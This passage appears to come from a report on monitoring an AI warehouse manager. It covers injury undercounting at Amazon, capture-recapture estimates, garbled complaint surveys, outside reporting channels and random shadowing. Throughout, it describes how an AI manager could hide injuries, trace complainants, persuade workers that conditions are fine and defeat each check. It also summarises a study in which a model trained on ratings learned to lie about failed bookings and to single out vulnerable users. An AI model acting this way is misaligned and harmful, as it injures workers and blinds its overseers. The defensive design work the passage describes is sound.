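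The next step is classification. A work-related injury is recordable if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer, treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness. Restrictions that apply only on the day of the injury don't count. According to the Senate HELP Committee, another slide in the 2022 deck appears to encourage staff to limit light duty to that day. The injury may still be recordable for another reason, but a strain that needs only ice and an afternoon of light duty isn't recordable. An AI manager probably has the most scope to keep injuries out of the records at this step, because it assigns duties. It can give a sore picker a week of scanning labels, call it rotation, and leave no record of a restriction.

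Type Investigations' *Off the Books* (2019) reports that Amazon safety staff wrote "non-recordable justifications" to argue for leaving injuries off the official log, and that two regional managers had to approve each justification. A former safety manager said that staff in his region often used the process to override a doctor's view that an injury had happened at work.

The employer then has seven days to enter a recordable injury in its log. At a Texas warehouse, OSHA found that Amazon had classed only 7 percent of 476 injuries from 2021 and 2022 as recordable. The low share proves little by itself, since Amazon's internal count includes small cuts. But the same site's 2023 log was blank when inspectors opened their case, although people had been hurt. In New York, OSHA found 11 injuries missing from one warehouse's log over a month and a half. A clinic worker in Kentucky told the committee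 that managers reworded injury reports. An AI manager that drafts the reports could do the same, which would be level 4 access.

OSHA's injury figures come from employers' logs. Since 2023 it has required larger establishments to submit a report on each case electronically, but these reports still give it only the employer's version. *When Do Workplace Injuries Occur?* (2025) analyses the times of 738,828 injuries from the first year of these reports. Outsiders can use such times to check whether recorded injuries disappear during the hours when a clinic is closed.

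Annual totals can also hide short-term rises in injuries, such as those an AI manager could cause by concentrating its harshest demands in a few weeks. Evans (2020), in *How Amazon hid its safety crisis*, obtained weekly records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses that showed injuries rising around Prime Day and the winter holidays. Amazon had claimed to know "for a fact" that recordable incidents did not increase during its busiest periods.

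### What the federal cases settled

In July 2022 OSHA began inspecting Amazon warehouses after referrals from federal prosecutors in New York. That December it cited the company for failing to record injuries properly at six warehouses, according to the US Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at six Amazon warehouse facilities*. In a later announcement, the department counted 14 violations. In 2023 OSHA found that Amazon had failed to ensure proper medical care for injured employees at a warehouse in Castleton, New York. The department mentioned at least six people with head injuries and four with back injuries.

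In the corporate-wide ergonomics settlement of December 2024, Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and to meet with OSHA twice a year to discuss injury trends. The settlement runs for two years unless either side ends it early. OSHA also withdrew the Castleton citation about medical care. Amazon said the citation had lacked merit, but OSHA told Supply Chain Dive that the withdrawal "in no way reflects" a finding to that effect, and that the agency was leaving the matter to the prosecutors.

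The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York has been investigating whether Amazon ran a fraudulent scheme to hide the true number of injuries and whether it misled lenders about its safety record. Amazon denies the allegations, according to Good Morning America. In April 2026, IBTimes UK's *Amazon Workers Allegedly Told to 'Keep Working' as Colleague Lies Dead* described the inquiry as still under way.

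Regulators have found injuries missing from Amazon's records, but nobody has established that Amazon hid them on purpose. *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (Associated Press, 2024) quotes an Amazon statement that a six-month OSHA investigation found "no intentional, willful, or systemic errors". However, since 2017 OSHA has been able to cite recordkeeping failures only from the previous six months, which makes a long-running pattern hard to prove. An operator that waits for proof of intent before setting up a second injury count could wait for years.

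### How much the official count misses

Researchers can estimate the gap by matching two sets of records case by case. One is usually the annual employer survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which draws on employers' logs. The other is claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages after a work injury.

Rosenman and colleagues did this in Michigan and concluded that the employer survey captured 32 percent of injuries and illnesses, while compensation records captured 66 percent. Boden and Ozonoff (2008) extended the work to six more states. According to *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments*, they estimated that compensation records missed over 180,000 lost-time injuries and the employer survey missed almost 340,000, including about 69,000 that both missed. That leaves about 111,000 injuries that only the employer survey caught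 and 271,000 that only compensation records caught. Compensation records were more complete, but replacing the log with them would have lost many cases.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own review, *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, gives estimates of 20 to 70 percent missing, depending on the state and the method. Some of that spread arises because state compensation systems use different definitions, so a case that appears in only one source wasn't necessarily hidden.

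Compensation records cover serious injuries more completely than minor ones. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* cites an Australian government survey in which 35.9 percent of people injured at work in 2010 had received compensation, compared with 80 percent of those whose injuries kept them off work for more than a week. These records would therefore miss more of the harm done by a manager that mostly causes minor injuries such as strains.

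All these figures describe human employers, and most date from before algorithmic management was common. They suggest how much an injury log can miss even when nobody is optimising the numbers in it.

Surveys can collect injury data directly from workers, without relying on the log. In a Washington State household survey, 6.4 percent of workers reported a work-related injury or illness in 2011–2014 (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017, *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*). Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago have surveyed Amazon warehouse workers. The share of respondents who say they have been hurt is not directly comparable with the company's official injury rate, which is the number of recordable cases per 100 full-time workers in a year. A survey of this kind counts people rather than cases, includes pain treated with only an ice pack, and may cover a worker's whole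 time at the company.

The difference can be large even if nobody hides anything. Suppose a warehouse has 18 injuries per 100 workers a year, of which 6 are recordable, and everyone faces the same risk. After three years, about 45 percent of the workers will have been hurt at least once:

*1 − 0.82³ = 0.45*

The official rate is still 6 per 100, and both figures are accurate. To detect suppression, the operator would have to ask workers in the survey whether an injury in the past 12 months led to a doctor's treatment, time off or restricted duties, and compare the answers with the log. People who have been hurt may also be more willing to respond, so the operator should draw the sample at random and follow up with those who don't reply.

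### Why severity needs its own count

Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe injuries than its conventional ones. Severe injuries were those that made the person miss work. Robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walks, and the researchers attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), they also read online posts in which workers at robotic sites described lighter work but, in some cases, targets two to three times higher.

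Whether the total goes up or down depends on the mix at the start. Applying the two percentages to three hypothetical warehouses gives:

| Before robots | After robots | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 severe, 20 non-severe | 48 severe, 35 non-severe | −17% |
| 66 severe, 34 non-severe | 40 severe, 60 non-severe | None |
| 40 severe, 60 non-severe | 24 severe, 106 non-severe | +30% |

An operator that tracked only severe injuries would see a large improvement in every row, while one that tracked only total injuries would see no change in the middle row. The study drew partly on records from 2016 to 2019, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) cautions that the study doesn't establish the network's current safety record.

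The middle row may also reflect how the employer responds to injuries, because recorded severity depends on that response as well as on the injury itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that employer policies may affect whether a case ends in days off or in restricted work. If robots had no effect on injuries but the warehouse put 26 more injured people on light duty instead of sending them home, its records would change in the same way. The evidence on pace makes it unlikely that this relabelling explains the whole finding, but it could explain some of it.

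The Nation (2024) reports that a 45-pound box hit a worker named Williams at the base of the neck. He was told he could not recover at home, and instead did administrative work on a computer for two and a half months. The magazine also cites a report by the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center, which found that Amazon may be moving lost-time cases into light duty to save on compensation.

Amazon's own figures are compatible with that but don't prove it. From 2019 to 2023, its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28 percent and its lost-time rate fell by 75 percent. If lost-time cases made up more than about 37 percent of recordable injuries in 2019, the rate of recordable injuries without lost time must have risen. Giving more injured workers light duty would produce this pattern, and so would robots that prevent falls but cause strains.

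An AI manager penalised for lost-time injuries can lower its penalty by moving every injured worker to desk work. Some workers will welcome this, and light duty can help recovery. But someone outside the warehouse should grade severity from the diagnosis, so that a torn tendon counts the same whether the worker spends the next month at home or checking receipts.

### Estimating injuries from two lists

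Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many cases are missing from both of two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals, and Boden and Ozonoff used it to estimate that 69,000 injuries were in neither of their sources.

Suppose a clinic's list has 60 injuries from one warehouse, a survey's list has 50, and 20 appear on both. The clinic therefore saw 20 of the 50 that the survey found, or 40 percent. If it saw 40 percent of all injuries, and it saw 60, there must have been 150:

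*estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150*

The two lists together contain 90 different injuries, so the estimate is that both missed another 60.

This method works well against a manager that can suppress only one list. If the manager kept a random half of the clinic's cases away, the clinic would record 30 injuries and the overlap with the other list would fall to 10. The estimate would still be 30 × 50 ÷ 10 = 150.

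Suppose the manager keeps another 100 injuries off both lists, perhaps by putting those workers on nights, when the clinic is closed, and leaving them off the roster from which the survey draws its sample. The lists still have 60 and 50 cases with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 150, but the true number is 250. The formula estimates the missing cases from the overlap, and workers who had no chance of appearing on either list don't affect that overlap.

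The manager can also lower the estimate by increasing the overlap. If it encourages people to fill in the survey while they wait at the clinic, and the overlap rises to 30 without changing the length of either list, the estimate drops to 100. An operator might welcome this as a way to raise the response rate.

Two lists can overlap too much even when no one manipulates them, which makes the two-list estimate too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a comparison with coroners' records of work deaths in Australia between 1989 and 1992. Safety authorities' statistics covered 35 percent of the deaths, compensation agencies covered 57 percent, and a third of the deaths were in neither, so about 25 percent were in both. With that overlap, the two-list formula would have estimated 79 deaths for every 100 in the coroners' records. That is fairly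 close, but deaths are harder to miss than injuries, and presumably no one was trying to influence both lists.

Clerical errors, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If misspelled names hide 5 of the 20 matches in the warehouse example, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. An operator that gets a surprisingly high figure should check the matching before accusing anyone.

A third source that the manager can't influence would reveal the hidden 100. Suppose interviewers use payroll records to contact workers at home and identify 50 injuries. About 30 of those should already be on one of the first two lists if the true total is 150, but only about 18 if it is 250. Payroll is a better starting point than the manager's roster, but it can leave out agency staff. *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2008) reports in its abstract that the six-state data excluded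 temporary employment agencies. If an AI manager gives its riskiest jobs to agency workers, their injuries might be missing from all three lists, so the interviewers need the agencies' payrolls too.

### Which sources a manager can reach

The lists should come from sources that the manager influences in different ways, or preferably not at all.

| Source | What it catches best | Manager's likely access | Main gap |
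|---|---|---|---|
| On-site clinic | Minor injuries, on the same day | Level 3, or 4 if the manager can edit clinic records | People who can't or won't go |
| Outside clinic | Strains and tears that need treatment | Level 3, through shifts and time off | Notes may not say that work was the cause |
| Compensation insurer | Long and costly injuries | Level 3, through light duty and pressure not to claim | People who never claim |
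| Emergency department | Sudden injuries, such as fractures | Close to level 0 | Slow damage from repetition |
| Household survey | Anything a person remembers | Level 0 | Few respondents from any one site |

These levels are judgements about a typical arrangement, and actual access can differ. If an insurer sends the employer a monthly claims report, for instance, any manager that can read it also has level 1 access. Prosecutors in New York have opened an online form where workers, supervisors and clinic staff can report injuries at Amazon without going through the employer. The form can reveal cases to investigate, but it can't give an injury rate because people choose whether to fill it in.

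The sources that are hardest for the manager to influence tend to be slow. Staff at an on-site clinic know about an injury within the hour, while Marcum and colleagues published their results for 2011–2014 in 2017. An AI manager might have rewritten its rota thousands of times by then. The operator could use clinic data as an early warning and the slower sources to check whether the clinic data is reliable. If the survey finds three times as many treated injuries as the log, the operator should also distrust the log in months when it shows few injuries.

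Small injury counts also delay detection. A site with 1,000 workers and a rate of 6 recordable injuries per 100 workers a year should expect 5 a month. Suppose the operator investigates any month with 10 or more. If injuries occur independently, this will happen by chance in about 3 percent of months. If the true rate doubles, it will happen in only 54 percent of months. Checking quarterly instead, with a threshold of 23 injuries, catches a doubling 92 percent of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms per check. For a team of 20, even a year is too short, because at double the usual rate the team still has a 9 percent chance of recording no injuries in that time.

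A manager that runs fifty such sites could raise injuries by a fifth at each one without setting off many alarms. The operator should therefore also total the injuries across all the manager's sites. The expected total for fifty sites would be 250 a month, and 300 would be well outside the normal variation.

Matching lists requires names or other identifiers, and a medical record can harm the person it describes if the wrong party sees it. A manager with access to the records could give someone with a weak back easier work, or could stop offering them shifts. An outside body should do the matching, replace names with codes, and release only totals. Totals can still reveal who was injured. If the shoulder injuries in a team go from 7 to 8 in a week when only one member was absent, the manager can infer who was hurt. Quarterly figures for large groups reduce that risk, but they also hide a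 problem confined to one small team. The outside body can still examine the figures for small teams and tell a named safety officer where to investigate, without sending the figures to any system the manager can read.

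## Worker feedback the manager cannot trace or steer

Workers often know that a job is hurting them before any clinic does, so the operator should ask them too. An AI manager can spoil their answers by tracing complaints to the people who made them, which discourages further complaints. It can also steer workers by changing what they believe or are willing to say. Anonymity helps against tracing, but an anonymous survey won't reveal an excessive workload if the manager has persuaded workers that it is normal.

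### Recording some false complaints on purpose

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, models a worker who may report a manager's possible misbehavior to someone who can intervene. The manager can threaten to retaliate if an intervention follows. If interventions happen only after complaints, the manager can trace each one to a complaint and threaten the worker specifically for complaining, so the worker keeps quiet. It can therefore be better to respond less closely to complaints and sometimes intervene when nobody has complained.

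Hard garbling applies this idea to surveys. Software records every "yes, I have a problem" as a yes and randomly changes some "no" answers to "yes". If the records leak, a worker with a recorded "yes" can plausibly say the software put it there.

The person running the survey can still work out how many people complained. Suppose 20 of 100 workers answer yes and 80 answer no. With a flip rate of 20 percent, the software changes 16 of the 80, so the records show 36 complaints. The calculation runs backwards from there:

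*true rate = (observed rate − flip rate) ÷ (1 − flip rate)*

*(0.36 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.20*

Only 20 of the 36 recorded complaints are real, so when the manager sees one, there is a 56 percent chance that the worker actually complained.

An older method, randomised response, leaves the randomising to the worker, who rolls a die in private and must answer "yes" on certain numbers whatever the truth. Frightened workers tend to ignore the die and answer "no". If everyone without a complaint does that, every "yes" is a real complaint, and the workers who answered "yes" lose their protection. In hard garbling, the software randomises the answers, so workers can't undo it.

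Garbling works well only if the manager avoids punishing workers who didn't complain. If the manager gave worse shifts to all 36 workers with a recorded "yes", it would punish everyone who complained and 16 people who hadn't. A human supervisor might avoid this so as not to alienate those 16, but a program might not. Complaining would then raise a worker's chance of a worse shift from 20 percent to 100 percent. Garbling would have narrowed that gap only from 100 points to 80.

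### The garment-factory experiment

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested hard garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from a university institute surveyed 2,245 workers by phone outside working hours, asking whether a line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

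The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling with a 20 percent flip rate. They also varied how much the interviewer chatted beforehand to build trust, and whether the survey asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

| Type of harassment | Reported under direct questions alone | Increase from hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
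| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment therefore rose to nearly four times their former level. These figures are estimates of what workers meant to report, after removing the flipped answers. Chatting first and leaving out the team had no reliable effect by themselves, but they may have made garbling work better.

The interviewers also told workers in the garbled group that the system made it safe to report a problem, and that reassurance may have been enough on its own. Boudreau and colleagues have some evidence against this. They asked everyone another sensitive question, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, without garbling the answers. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely than the others to answer yes, so they had apparently noticed that the protection no longer applied. Most also answered two questions about the method correctly.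 The researchers still don't consider the question settled, and suggest a trial with the same reassuring words but a flip rate of only 1 in 100.

The workers in this experiment had human supervisors and answered a single survey about harassment, so the results are only indirect evidence about an AI manager that pushes the pace of work. The results still suggest that direct questions can leave most of a serious problem unreported when people fear retaliation. An operator that asks "Is the manager treating you well?" in a company app should expect the same underreporting.

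The interviewers heard each worker's real answer, so workers would lose the protection if an operator let the AI manager's own voice agent make the calls. The manufacturer's HR department supplied the phone numbers, and most non-response came from people the interviewers couldn't reach. An AI manager that maintains the staff list could make workers unreachable by not updating it. The researchers also had to discard 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers, so even a survey run by outsiders needs checking.

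### Small teams, cameras and chat logs

Random flips make estimates much less precise for small teams than for large groups. If the software flips each "no" independently and the true rate is 20 percent, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points for a team of ten, compared with 1.4 for a group of a thousand. A small team's estimate can even be negative, since one recorded complaint among ten workers gives −12.5 percent.

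Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by fixing the number of flips in advance, at 2 in every 10 workers. For a team of ten with two real complaints, that cuts the standard error to about 7 points. They acknowledge that it also weakens the protection. If the manager knows that the software picked exactly two people in a team and sees three recorded complaints, at least one must be real, whereas with independent flips all three could be false.

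A manager with other evidence can do better still. At a 20 percent flip rate, a recorded "yes" multiplies the odds that the worker complained by five, whatever the manager thought before:

| Manager's estimate beforehand | After one recorded "yes" |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 80% | 95% |

An AI manager may know more than a human supervisor about who is unhappy, because it may have a worker's message about a sore shoulder, footage of the worker stopping to rub it, and a log of who disputed last week's rota. If this evidence already makes it 80 percent sure that the worker is unhappy, garbling the survey answers adds little doubt. Free-text answers are riskier still, because a language model can compare a complaint's wording with months of a worker's chat messages. The survey should use fixed answers, or an outsider should paraphrase what workers write.

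Repeated surveys cause a similar problem. If the software draws new flips each month, three recorded complaints in a row multiply the odds by 125, raising an initial probability of 20 percent to 97 percent. If it keeps the same flips for each worker permanently, a record that changes from "no" to "yes" can only be a real complaint. It is safer never to give the manager individual answers, garbled or not, and to treat garbling as protection in case they leak.

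The manager can also trace a complaint through the response to it. If a safety officer visits a team the day after one of its members complains, the manager can infer the complaint without seeing the survey. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study this problem for an auditor who receives confidential reports and chooses which organisation to inspect next. They assume that the organisation knows the auditor's method and sees every inspection, and they aim to limit how much any single report changes the probabilities of the inspections it sees.

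Their guarantee limits how well the organisation can infer from inspections whether a particular report exists. Whatever rule the organisation uses, its rate of correct detections can exceed its rate of false alarms by at most *δ*. If *δ* = 0.1, an organisation that initially considers the report as likely to exist as not has at most a 55 percent chance of guessing correctly after seeing the inspections.

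Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to a running count of complaints for each site, then inspecting the site with the highest noisy count. The errors shrink as the gap between the two highest counts grows. The more obvious method, inspecting a random site some of the time and the site with the most complaints otherwise, performs badly. With ten warehouses, picking at random finds the one with the most complaints 10 percent of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that, at *δ* = 0.1, the obvious method can't do better than 20 percent.

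That could suit an operator with many warehouses and plenty of complaints. In a single warehouse where one team has three complaints and another has two, the noise would probably hide the difference. The guarantee also covers each report separately, so it is five times weaker for someone who files five. A small operator may do better to inspect on a random schedule, regardless of complaints, and use them only to decide what to look for.

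### When the manager changes the answers

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 workers had a complaint. If the manager convinces half of those 20 that the pace is normal, only 10 workers answer yes. The software changes 18 of the other 90 answers to yes, so the records show 28 yes answers. The formula gives (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 10 percent, which correctly estimates how many workers complained but is only half the number who had reason to.

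*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system can learn to steer people without anyone intending it. The researchers repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

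In another setting, users discussed personal problems with the model. The researchers set up only 2 percent of them to give good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this difference.

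The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety training data did little in the personal-problems setting, even when it made up three quarters of the data. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. An AI manager trained on satisfaction scores could similarly learn to discourage workers from filing reports, for example by telling them that the process takes weeks.

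An operator that rewards its manager for worker satisfaction creates the same kind of incentive. In a workforce of 1,000, 2 percent is 20 people, too few to move the average score much. They might be the newest workers, those most anxious to please or those most worried about losing their visas. The manager also has more information about them than the model had about its simulated users, because it deals with the same people every day.

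The experiment does not show that every AI manager will behave this way. The model learned this behaviour through repeated training on ratings, so a manager whose developers never train it on staff feedback can't learn it that way, though one with a long memory might still adapt to which approaches work. The users were simulated, and the models are old and small. Williams and colleagues also point out that raters are harder to exploit when the model has no information about them, because it can't tailor its behaviour to each one. That is a good reason to have outsiders rate the manager's conduct and to keep workers' ratings out of its reward and training.

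The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026), tested AI systems that researchers had simply instructed to persuade. People discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human. The AI systems moved their opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite competitive debaters, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes, moved them by about 8.

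In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and people mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

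This suggests that an AI manager's long, well-informed reply to "my back hurts" could change how a worker thinks about the job. An operator could limit the manager to short messages, but that would only weaken the persuasion, since the slowed-down AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

One AI effect on opinions had shrunk from about 13 points to about 2 when measured five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A manager that talks to its staff all day could renew the effect before it fades, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to it. Their participants also had no history with the AI and no stake in the answer. A picker with a sore back has direct evidence, and may have learned to ignore the manager, as a clerk at Andon Market sometimes did. But a manager may also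 have more influence than the persuaders in the study, because it can assign night shifts and they could not.

To make steering harder, the operator can ask about events instead of opinions. "Did you miss a break this week?" leaves less room for persuasion than "Is your workload reasonable?", and somebody can check some of the answers against other records. The operator can also test for steering directly by restricting the manager to bare task instructions in some randomly chosen teams for a month. If complaints rise there while the pace and the injuries stay the same, the manager's conversation was probably keeping them down. (Or people were annoyed at losing somebody to ask, so the survey should cover that too.)

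### Channels run by third parties

Another approach is to let workers take complaints to a separate body run by people with no stake in the manager's output. The best-known example is in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. They told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead.

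Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send the system confidential reports, with their names on a detachable strip so that an analyst can call them with questions. NASA then returns the strip, removes identifying details and publishes information others can learn from. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

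A system like the one NASA runs for pilots could collect reports of dangerous instructions from AI managers. This would be particularly useful because many sites may run the same model, so an order that nearly hurts someone in one warehouse could recur in fifty others. Workers would need immunity too, since anyone who reports that the manager told them to skip a safety check is also admitting that they skipped it. But they would have less to gain from reporting than pilots, who have a strong reason to do it because it helps protect their licences. NASA also warns that its reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them.

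A union steward can raise a complaint on behalf of a whole team without naming any one worker, and the union has lawyers and bargaining power if the employer retaliates. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) describes whistleblowing as a game in which the boss has an ally who can intimidate people, and the whistleblower needs a regulator with real power on their side. A union can supply some of that power. It can also counter the manager's steering by telling workers what pace is normal elsewhere. But a union has its own interests, and may press hardest on the complaints that help it in negotiations.

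Gig workers, who have worked under software managers for years, have started collecting their own data. In 2020, shoppers for Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company, suspected that a new pay formula had cut their earnings. A worker organiser and an MIT researcher set up a text-message service that read the pay figures from workers' screenshots. About 200 shoppers took part, and roughly 40 percent of them were earning less. The same year a courier, Armin Samii, wrote a browser extension that compared the distances Uber Eats paid for with the distances on a map. Worker Info Exchange, a British group, uses data-protection law to request drivers' records from the platforms.

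Samii's method is the hardest for a manager to influence because the map does not belong to the platform. The platform does control what workers can screenshot in the app and what it releases in response to a data request. Warehouse workers could keep similar records of their steps, heart rates and missed breaks if their employer lets them carry phones or watches.

| Access level | Reports to an outside body | Union | Workers' own data |
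|---|---|---|---|
| 0: knows it exists | Works as intended | Works as intended | Works as intended |
| 1: reads past results | May recognise an incident that only one worker saw | Learns which complaints the union pursues | Learns what workers can measure, and may shift the burden elsewhere |
| 2: knows when and by whom | Sees who files a report from a work device | Sees who meets the steward | Sees who takes part |
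| 3: shapes what goes in | Persuades workers that an incident is not worth reporting | Puts the steward on another shift | Changes what the app displays |
| 4: alters records or rules | No route, unless it hosts the system | Can alter only the records the employer supplies | Can alter the platform's records, but not copies that workers keep |

Outside channels work well at level 4 because the manager doesn't run them. They are weaker at level 2 because people often use the employer's phones, chat and premises. In the United States, spying on union activity is generally illegal, but a manager that reads all workplace chat to assign tasks may still come across union business. The channel needs its own phone number or website that workers can use at home.

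None of the three is safe at level 3 from a manager that talks workers out of complaining. The best protection at that level may be for the outsiders to go to the workers, since someone who would never start a complaint may still answer a question. The garment researchers have moved in this direction. According to Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being*, three of them ran a further trial with the Amader Kotha Helpline, a phone line for Bangladeshi garment workers. The trial assigned whole factories at random and included five mobile surveys over a year. Interviewing randomly chosen workers after a shift is another way to reach those who don't come forward.

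### Noisy and malicious complaints

A single garbled or anonymous complaint is weak evidence, as an employer may object, and no one should lose a job over a record that has a 44 percent chance of being a random flip. But Boudreau and colleagues suggest responses that are reasonable even if the complaint is false, such as a training course or a more thorough review. Responding this way is easier with an AI manager, because it has no career that a false complaint could damage. If the estimates suggest a problem, the operator can lower the pace cap for a week and send somebody to look.

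Garbling does not remove malicious complaints. If 5 of the 80 contented workers falsely say yes, the records show 40 complaints and the formula gives 25 percent instead of 20. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that workers hoping for promotion were making false reports to bring down a supervisor. Such reports should have been more common among workers with at least eight years of schooling, the informal requirement for becoming a supervisor, but the researchers found no consistent pattern.

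That is only mildly reassuring here, because complaints about an AI manager carry less stigma than reports of sexual harassment, and workers have an ordinary reason to exaggerate, since enough complaints about the pace may slow it down. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model suggests that the operator should begin with mild responses and enough garbling that people are willing to complain, then strengthen the response without making individual complaints any easier to identify. The change in the number of complaints then puts bounds on the true amount of misbehaviour, even if some workers lie. The garment experiment carried out only the first step.

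Requiring a second complainant before acting can miss most cases, even though it seems fairer. In the garment plants, an estimated 72 percent of teams had at least one worker who reported threats, but only 17 percent of those teams had a second. Keeping complaints secret until two people have made the same one doesn't solve this either. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) finds, in a model with two potential accusers, that this secrecy can't produce both highly informative reports and few offences. Requiring a second complainant is more reasonable for complaints about pace, which usually affects a whole team, than for complaints about an order the manager gave to one person.

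The manager can also influence whether colleagues support a worker's complaint. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service, assumes that genuine reports tend to attract more support from colleagues than vexatious ones, so whoever judges a report can use that support as evidence that it is genuine. If an AI manager has persuaded the rest of the team that nothing is wrong, a genuine complaint will lack support and look vexatious. The investigator should therefore start with evidence that doesn't depend on colleagues' opinions, such as the release gate's count or the weight of the boxes.

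## Random shadowing: whom to observe and how often

Shadowing puts an observer from outside production on the floor to find out what the manager tells people to do. Neither the release gate's log nor the injury lists record this.

### One shadowed shift

A computer that the manager can't access randomly picks which team and shift to observe. If it picks from the manager's own rota, a shift that the manager adds at the last minute can't be selected. The safety office can avoid this by picking a random time instead, such as 03:40 next Tuesday, and then choosing among the teams whose badges show they are at work at that time.

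Suppose the draw selects twelve pickers working nights. The observer learns the location a few hours ahead and arrives with the team. An open observer introduces herself and explains that she has come to check on the manager, not the workers. A covert observer clocks on as an agency worker.

During the shift, the observer counts picks over several random five-minute periods so that the safety office can check her figures against the gate's log. She times the breaks and notes who worked through them. If an instruction looks unsafe, she copies its exact wording and records what the worker did about it, because the remedy depends on whether a picker climbed the shelving on the manager's orders or to save time. At the end, away from the cameras, she asks everyone whether anything hurt that day and whether they reported it.

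The observer completes a standard form before going home, leaving out workers' names, and sends it to a safety officer who can lower the pace cap. If anyone is in immediate danger, she stops the work, even if that reveals she is an observer. Other findings are handled in a monthly batch, because a correction the next morning would reveal which shift she had watched.

### Open observers change what workers do

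People often behave differently when they know somebody is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Hospitals have measured it well because auditors check whether staff clean their hands, and electronic counters keep recording hand cleaning after the auditors leave.

In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) tracked sanitiser use in a German intensive care unit with Wi-Fi counters on the dispensers. A trained student openly observed staff in ten morning sessions and found that they cleaned their hands on 70 percent of the occasions that called for it. The dispensers recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour during those sessions, compared with 2.6 at the same time on other days. Use returned to its usual level as soon as the student stopped observing.

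The researchers adjusted the observed compliance rate down by 24 percent and estimated that staff complied about 53 percent of the time when unobserved. The two averages they give imply a reduction of a third, which would put the estimate at about 47 percent. A hygiene specialist well known to the staff had recorded 80 to 85 percent in the same unit over the years, so how much observation raises compliance probably depends on who is watching.

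The effect of open observation also depends on who is being watched, so an operator can't correct for it by applying the same factor to everyone. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, matched 3,047 pairs of open and covert observations at a hospital in Taiwan. Hand hygiene compliance was 78 percent under open observation and 55 percent under covert observation. Nurses had much higher compliance than doctors when observed openly (84 percent against 68) but slightly lower compliance when observed covertly (54 against 57). An operator that compares two warehouse teams by open observation could therefore investigate the wrong one.

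Pickers who know that somebody is watching may fetch the step, ask for help with a heavy box and take their whole break. The release gate can do the job of the Wi-Fi dispensers here, because it counts picks on every shift. If a team is consistently slower when an observer is present, her other findings are probably too favourable as well. She should rely most on the manager's messages, since workers on their best behaviour can't change the wording of an order. (The manager can, if it recognises her.)

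### Covert co-workers and people who take the job

A covert co-worker avoids much of this effect but has to do the job while observing, so can't openly take notes. Wu and colleagues' covert observers were mostly medical students on placement. They memorised what they saw as short codes and wrote them down after two or three observations.

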